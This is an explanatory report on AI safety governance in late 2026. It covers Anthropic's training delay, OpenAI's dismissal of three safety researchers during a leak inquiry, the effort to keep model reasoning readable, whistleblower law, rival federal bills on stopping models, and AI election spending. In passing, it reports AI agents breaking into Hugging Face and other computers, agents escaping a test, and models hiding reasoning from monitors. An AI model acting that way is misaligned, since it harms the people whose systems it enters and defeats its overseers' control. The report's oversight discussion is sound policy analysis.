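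Forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. Paul Christiano is the most alarmed of those in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warning that AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right about the size of the delay, because six weeks may matter a good deal to a company trying to stay ahead of OpenAI but hardly affect when somebody builds dangerous AI. Anthropic's work in those weeks could still matter, particularly if better security stops another country from stealing the next model.

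### Why the executives acted

Company leaders may have made these decisions because they feared catastrophe, and Amodei has written about the risks for years. But the companies also had commercial reasons to slow down.

OpenAI's delays are weak evidence that it would slow down a model that behaved well in tests but was dangerously good at AI research. It would have had good commercial reasons to stop a training run that had escaped its controls, or to cancel a launch over unauthorised behaviour, even if nobody there believed that AI could cause extinction. A model that breaks into other people's computers is a faulty product, and a business will hesitate to give an AI agent its passwords after reading about such break-ins, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed by late September.

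Anthropic's stock-market listing is harder to interpret. Amodei published his September essay while the company was preparing to sell shares, and announced the delay 11 days after trading began. The prospectus had already listed the delay as a risk to investors, beside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors. Tech Trenches correctly concludes that the company presented one fact to two audiences, but both descriptions were accurate, and the October disclosure shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before it had a share price to support.

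Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement. Investors might react very differently to a six-month delay than they did to this six-week one.

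Executives also face legal pressure to slow down. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

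If a company's leaders have publicly warned that AI could cause a disaster and its model later causes one, the company will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A record of delays and extra safeguards would help it argue that it had taken reasonable care. Amodei accepts that standard, at least in public. In his November essay, he says that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI safety law.

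The risk of being sued gives a company that has already issued warnings a reason to act on them, but it also gives a more cautious company a reason to say nothing, and its lawyers may advise staff to do the same. If plaintiffs win by quoting candid executives, employees may find it harder to say publicly, as Evan Hubinger did, that their employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

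## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The dismissals came nineteen days after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. The researchers say OpenAI dismissed them for working with outside safety organisations and putting safety first. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but has not said publicly what the information was.

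Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested whether models pursued unintended aims. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to use. According to the three researchers' open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, she also coined the term "pacing" that the July letter made popular.

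### A campaign to keep reasoning readable

Since late 2024, OpenAI's leading models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and read it to catch models misbehaving. OpenAI's investigators used it to study how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a company could build models that do more of their thinking in internal numbers that nobody can read. Such models might be more capable, but they would be harder to supervise.

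In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to preserve this readable reasoning. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The issue became urgent in the summer of 2026, when staff at several companies discussed efforts to develop more opaque models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, then wrote a proposal for companies to give up such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

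By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive before giving Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and that OpenAI had already authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

The proposal was narrower than the July pacing letter because it would have ruled out one kind of design and left companies free to improve their models in other ways. It still depended on competitors acting together, so Balesni had to talk to outsiders about a subject that OpenAI guarded closely.

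### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and worried that it might start a race to build models nobody could monitor. The three researchers say they were not the source and had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work on limits that all companies would accept.

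Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security officers found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

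Greenblatt, whom OpenAI suspected, denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR had also hired him as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face records, so Korbak had to talk to him for his job. This made the chats hard for outsiders to judge. Korbak says he contacted him through both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal.

The two sides have given these accounts:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
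|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once |
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their jobs, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything | They mishandled information outside established procedures |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security precaution | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
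| An executive's email that Wang opened | She opened it by accident and told the executive within minutes | The company had no problem with her access itself |
| Explanation given | Each heard a different reason, and none received one in writing | Individual employment matters should generally stay private |

Both sides confirm the dismissals, the inquiry and the use of Signal. The researchers' account is the only evidence for the reasons given in the exit meetings, because OpenAI put nothing in writing. The most specific early allegation came from unnamed people who told the Wall Street Journal that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI's own statements have been vaguer. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not tie the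 dismissals to METR. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI as also telling NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that such work was part of the complaint.

OpenAI's fullest statement, printed by Financial Express, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The researchers mention rumours about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them. No public evidence links the memo to the breach or identifies who gave The Information its story.

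The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at once. The timing proves little, since a company that suspected three people of a joint leak would naturally confront them together. The differing reasons are harder to explain, because an email opened by mistake has no obvious connection to Signal chats with Greenblatt. And if OpenAI did not object to Wang's access, it has not said what it did object to.

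Some evidence favours OpenAI. The three had criticised the company openly for weeks and kept their jobs. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard. On 28 September, three days before the dismissals, the company cancelled a model launch after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Managers may still have lost patience with these three critics.

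In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him hopes the dismissals were only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A security team looking for a leak could easily treat missing messages as a sign of guilt. OpenAI may also have evidence that would justify the dismissals. Without seeing such evidence, the public cannot tell whether the company punished dissent, made a mistake or caught a serious breach.

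### Why OpenAI keeps secrets

On 30 September, the day before the dismissals, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, and a court has yet to decide the case. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

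No public evidence links the three researchers to the recorder, but the case shows why a company would investigate its own staff. A spy with an employee's badge can get past most of its defences. A stolen design could save a competitor or a foreign government months of work. A government that has just slowed its own companies would lose part of the benefit if others could copy those companies' methods.

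Secrecy about model designs can also improve safety. If a technique makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, publishing it invites competitors to adopt it, as Pachocki and the three researchers feared. Anthropic, which gives METR much broader access than OpenAI, also tells its staff not to share model architectures. But the architecture largely determines whether people can read a model's reasoning. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture can measure how readable the current model's reasoning is, but will struggle to judge whether the next design will make it less readable.

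Disappearing messages protect a conversation from anyone who later steals or hacks a phone, but they also destroy the record that could show an employer the conversation was innocent. An approved channel that stored messages securely would have protected both Korbak and OpenAI.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. By mid-January, less than two months after Altman's return, OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

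Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. He believed that OpenAI used the document as a pretext and had actually dismissed him for taking concerns about its security to the board. As in the 2026 cases, he had shared material with outside researchers, OpenAI investigated, and he thought the stated reason was not the real one.

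The most important difference is that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it fired him for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks this made the company look worse, and that the experience may have influenced how it handled the later dismissals. Naming the offence lets outsiders judge whether the punishment fits, which gives a company a reason to say less the next time. A company may also have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees.

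Korbak had a stronger claim than Aschenbrenner that his contact with outsiders was legitimate, because OpenAI had appointed him to work with METR. He and his two colleagues also published their detailed account sooner, a week after their dismissal. Aschenbrenner's became public about two months after his, by which time OpenAI had dropped its lifetime ban on criticism.

### Which conduct the law protects

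California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so the researchers would need to show that OpenAI dismissed them for doing something the law protects. The main legal grounds they could use offer very different levels of protection.

| What an employee does | Example | Likely protection under California's whistleblower laws |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the company in public | Korbak's post of 11 September | Little or none |
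| Warns a manager | Reporting that a model is hiding its plans from monitors | Good for risk staff who reasonably believe there is a specific catastrophic danger |
| Talks to an evaluator the company has invited | Korbak's work with METR | None for that contact alone |
| Reports to an authority | Taking the same warning to the attorney general | Good, on the same conditions as a warning to a manager |
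| Gives a company secret to a reporter | The leak to The Information, whoever was responsible | None |

SB 53 probably covers all three researchers as people responsible for handling the risk of "critical safety incidents". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Much of Korbak's and Balesni's work was on preserving the means to detect such deception.

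SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A researcher could therefore be safer telling the state about a dangerous model than telling METR, even if OpenAI had brought METR in to look for such dangers. Researchers need the company's permission to talk to evaluators. The three researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, which made that permission uncertain.

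The reason for the dismissals matters for any legal claim the researchers might bring. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he communicated with METR, as he says he was told, the law probably doesn't protect him. But in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was his months of warnings to colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. The law could protect warnings to his managers if he reasonably believed the warnings revealed a specific and substantial danger. A general argument against opaque designs would probably not be enough, but evidence about a particular model might be.

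If he showed that such a warning contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which could hardly meet it without producing the findings it has kept private. Few cases are likely to get that far. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and the paper argues that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

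Trade secrets also complicate reports to the authorities. California's general whistleblower statute does not stop employers from acting against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception. A researcher whose warning depends on a secret design would therefore do better to rely on SB 53 and go to the attorney general or a federal authority. The Washington Post reported in late September that one such authority, the Federal Trade Commission, had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

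### What the researchers asked for and what OpenAI did

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and published it on 8 October. They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked the company to:

1. keep Altman's promise of continuing, employee-like access for outside evaluators;
2. preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and stop developments that would reduce it further;
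3. support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, with clear rules for such contact.

A research leader had already told staff, in a memo of 7 October, that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The company had little to lose by agreeing, since it could hardly have publicly opposed open discussion or the ability to monitor models.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November. They had also feared that evaluators would get much narrower access than Altman had promised, which proved largely correct. Apollo sent six people for four months, while Transluce got an initial six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz points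 out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given that Altman had already promised far more, "nobody had a good answer". His account suggests that the company was falling short of the promise before it dismissed him, so the dismissals cannot fully explain the narrow terms of access. OpenAI replied to critics that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

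Most of the evidence that staff became less willing to speak comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI employees said nothing in public about the dismissals, which was unusual for a workforce that argues freely online. They may have been afraid, believed the company, or avoided commenting on a personnel matter. No survey or count of internal complaints has established whether staff became less willing to speak.

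The new access rules could discourage staff from speaking up even if the dismissals did not. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more people, but a worried engineer who is not on the list cannot approach Apollo without the company finding out. By contrast, Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR unless it falls into a restricted category.

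## Lobbying on federal AI bills and money in the 2026 elections

AI companies still decide what outside evaluators may see, and no American official has a power designed to stop a dangerous model. A federal law could change both, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. By then, insiders had drafted legislation, lobbied over it, and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections.

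Few employees help decide what an AI company asks Congress for. Policy staff typically turn the leaders' views into a published proposal, and lobbyists find out which parts legislators would accept. The chief executive can change the position at any stage. A researcher can only try to persuade these people, which requires knowing what they are proposing.

Anthropic published its proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said policymakers wanted to see the ideas as a bill, so the company shared a draft with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Politico obtained the draft, and Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Wiblin complained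 that pushing the bill privately had made it very hard for anyone inside or outside the company to object.

### How Anthropic's draft would stop a model

The draft would let the government stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model, but only through one procedure:

1. An independent evaluator finds that a model poses an imminent risk, and must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The AI company may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
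2. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case that explains how the model could cause catastrophic harm, and when.
3. The department takes the case to the federal district court in Washington, DC. It must prove that the risk is imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge decides from scratch, without deferring to the department.
4. Any order expires after 45 days. To renew it, the government must prove the whole case again.

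The danger must also be as large as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model, though the government would keep its export controls.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause human extinction next year. Wiblin points out that this might not be enough for an order, because the draft covers only a "present or impending" risk. The government could argue that the risk is present now even if the disaster is a year away. Even with so many lives at stake, the company could reply that no disaster is impending and that nobody can say how or when one would happen.

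The 45-day limit is also short. Even if a court found a model imminently dangerous, an emergency order against it would initially last only three days longer than the six-week minimum delay Anthropic set for its own next training run.

### What the states would lose

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that, for earlier technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified food, Congress generally overrode state laws to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the others, or to use federal expertise. It rarely did so without replacing them with a federal rule.

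All three reasons apply to frontier AI to some extent, since companies sell the same models in every state and federal agencies know the most about weapons. But the industry's first big attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the White House backed in 2025, offered nothing to replace those laws. Anthropic lobbied Congress to reject the ban. According to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), this angered administration officials, who also resented the company for hiring several former Biden staff. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

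Anthropic's own draft does offer a replacement for the state rules it would override. The draft would override most of California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, because states could no longer require AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests, submit to independent evaluation or report incidents. States would keep their whistleblower laws, child protection laws and common law on liability.

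The draft also lists halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk among the powers states would lose. But a drafting mistake left this clause unconnected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under the leaked text. Wiblin finds it hard to see why the clause is there unless Anthropic meant to take the power away.

States have begun to want that power. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that California be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Eight states suing OpenAI have asked the court to bar further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Such efforts might fail if Anthropic corrected the clause and Congress passed the bill, even if the Commerce Secretary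 refused to act.

Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its draft is consistent with that position only if its federal rules are strong, and its critics say they are not.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the bill would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does, according to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He objected most to the combination of a high bar for federal action and limits on the states. He also noted that the draft requires the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, but doesn't require it to weigh anything in the order's favor. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, asked how Anthropic could watch the Hugging Face break-in and still think its ideas from June were enough.

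Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information, but pointed out that evaluators would need no government licence and would therefore compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome assessments.

Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of a government that could stop it "at the drop of a hat". That fear is understandable, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February and the government made it suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against a vindictive official, but it doesn't help when an official refuses to act, which is just as serious a problem under a president who has rejected a slowdown. Wiblin suggested letting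 state attorneys general petition the same court. The judge would still prevent abuse, but stopping a model would no longer depend on one cabinet member.

Cimino replied to four criticisms within days of the leak.

| Criticism | Cimino's answer | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| The bill overrides too much state law | Congress should do this only for a stronger national standard, as it did with nuclear safety | Clearer room for states to set standards for evaluators and regulate companies' capacity to shut models down |
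| The bar for stopping a model is too high | The power is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse | More discussion |
| The harm thresholds are too high | They come from California law | To consider changing them |
| The bill ignores the summer's incidents | Courts could halt a model's internal use, and companies would have to report some escapes | Stricter incident reporting, rules for evaluators and policies for adjusting the pace of the industry |

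The draft's power over internal use is valuable because it would cover recursive self-improvement. Even Mowshowitz, who called the draft unacceptable, described this power as a big improvement on earlier proposals. The promise to the states is weaker than it looks because, as Wiblin noted, a state could require companies to have an off switch but apparently could not order them to use it.

There is little evidence that objections from staff changed anything. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to speak up, arguing that AI companies worry about losing staff who decide their employer is in the wrong. That worry gives staff some influence, but the four criticisms Cimino answered had all appeared in public, and no account has emerged of an employee getting a clause changed. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the episode better, and blamed communication.

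Anthropic's position became more ambitious. Amodei's essay of 30 November, six weeks after the leak, proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which the draft lacked. But he had called for pacing in September, and Cimino had already said that the company was working out how to put those ideas into law. Public criticism and private complaints from staff may have sped up that work.

### Who could delay a model under the rival bills

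According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI proposals by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in who could delay a model and what that person would have to show.

| Proposal | Who could delay a model | What they would have to show | Status in early December 2026 |
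|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Secretary's request | Imminent catastrophic risk, and no milder remedy | Leaked draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary finding is enough at first | In a House committee since July; its Democratic sponsor is revising it |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Nothing in advance, because a developer needs approval before release | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
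| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, and the testing centre CAISI for limits on pace | That a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to Anthropic's draft. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would let the Secretary keep a model off with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then a final order of 90. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The model could be off for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding, three times as long as under the first order in Anthropic's draft.

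When the dispute is heard matters even more than how long the model is stopped. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops before the dispute is heard, but Anthropic wants the government to have to win the dispute first. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about two hours, so the threat of prosecution for wilful violations would probably deter it more.

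Like Anthropic's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", so a Secretary worried about a disaster next year might hesitate to use the Act. Its advantage over the draft is that the Secretary could act on a reasonable reading of those words before a judge ruled on them.

Schiff's MONITOR Act avoids the problem by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The government already does something similar without a dedicated law. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI described the export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June as a "de facto licensing regime". A formal licence would be more predictable, but one that covered only releases would not restrict how companies use their models internally.

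The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much it puts into developing them, and could require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

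Most of these powers would begin only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Anthropic kept improving its models at the pace METR measured in October, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in about three years. The bill would also give considerable power to CAISI, which still had no permanent leader in November.

A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems already offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and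 one of the models had not been released.

### What the companies want and what Congress might pass

Anthropic has been more specific than its competitors about who should be able to stop a model, which is partly why it has attracted more criticism. OpenAI has preferred federal rules to state ones since it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman called for standards that keep people in control. Meta set up its own super PAC partly to fight state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single set of national rules and estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

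The industry has been losing the argument over preemption. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that federal rules should be a floor and that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards (ARI (2026)). Obernolte and Trahan's bill originally barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version. None of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws, so all three conflict on this point with the draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

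In September, Obernolte hoped for a full House vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strong law therefore won't pass unless it has substantial Republican support or the president changes his mind.

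### The money behind Leading the Future and Public First

Insiders also tried to influence who would sit in that Congress. The law limits how much a person may give directly to a candidate, but a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with the support of Brockman and other technology executives. The network campaigns for a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025) in place of separate state laws.

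*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) puts donations behind Leading the Future at $125 million, based on Federal Election Commission records. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that $125 million was the network's own total for 2025, that its main committee had reported only $50.3 million, and that its nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

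Two former members of Congress, one from each party, started Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Its political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei also gave money himself, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The article reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

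It is unclear how much ordinary staff gave. In 2026 an individual could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A thousand well-paid researchers who each gave the maximum to the same candidate could raise $7 million, nearly as much as Leading the Future spent on its most expensive target.

That target was Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. The table gives the results of some of the races where the groups spent heavily.

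| Candidate | Money from supporters of light regulation | Money from supporters of stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | $8 million against | $15 million for | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for | None reported | Lost her Senate seat |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | More than $500,000 for | More than $1 million against | Lost |
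| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | None reported | $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | None reported | More than $1.6 million for | Won the primary |

The figures for Graham, Flint and Wiener come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Foushee's come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The money against Flint came from Guardrails Alliance, another group critical of the industry.

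### Why a win does not show that money worked

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races undecided. Public First won ten of its 17 races. Leading the Future's higher win rate is not evidence that it was more effective, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. A super PAC that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance can expect 42 victories without changing any votes.

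The national mood also makes the results harder to interpret. Democrats won in places where they had not been competitive for years, and Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's money might have narrowed her defeat, and the winning Democrats whom Public First backed might have won without its support.

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. The attacks may have helped him at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Bores was nowhere near the front of a crowded field until Leading the Future made him its first target. The result alone cannot show what effect the money had, because that depends on how the primary would have gone without either side's advertising.

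The advertisements often avoided AI, too. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas Republican did not mention AI directly, so a voter persuaded by it was not voting for lighter AI regulation.

A super PAC can also influence legislators who fear becoming its next target, even if its money decides few elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate legislators, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If it succeeded, the effect did not last. The bills became stricter after Bores lost, and Wiener is going to Congress. Donors also withdrew some of their money. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, and Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms. In an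 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good, which made the industry's open support less useful to a candidate.

AI insiders funded both sides because they disagree about regulation, and the boom has made people in both camps rich. The two networks spent $23 million on Bores's House primary, much of it to counter each other. The dispute is also less clear-cut than the advertising suggested, because Anthropic provided half the funding for the group that supported Wiener and Bores, then circulated a bill that would have overridden most of the laws the two of them had written.
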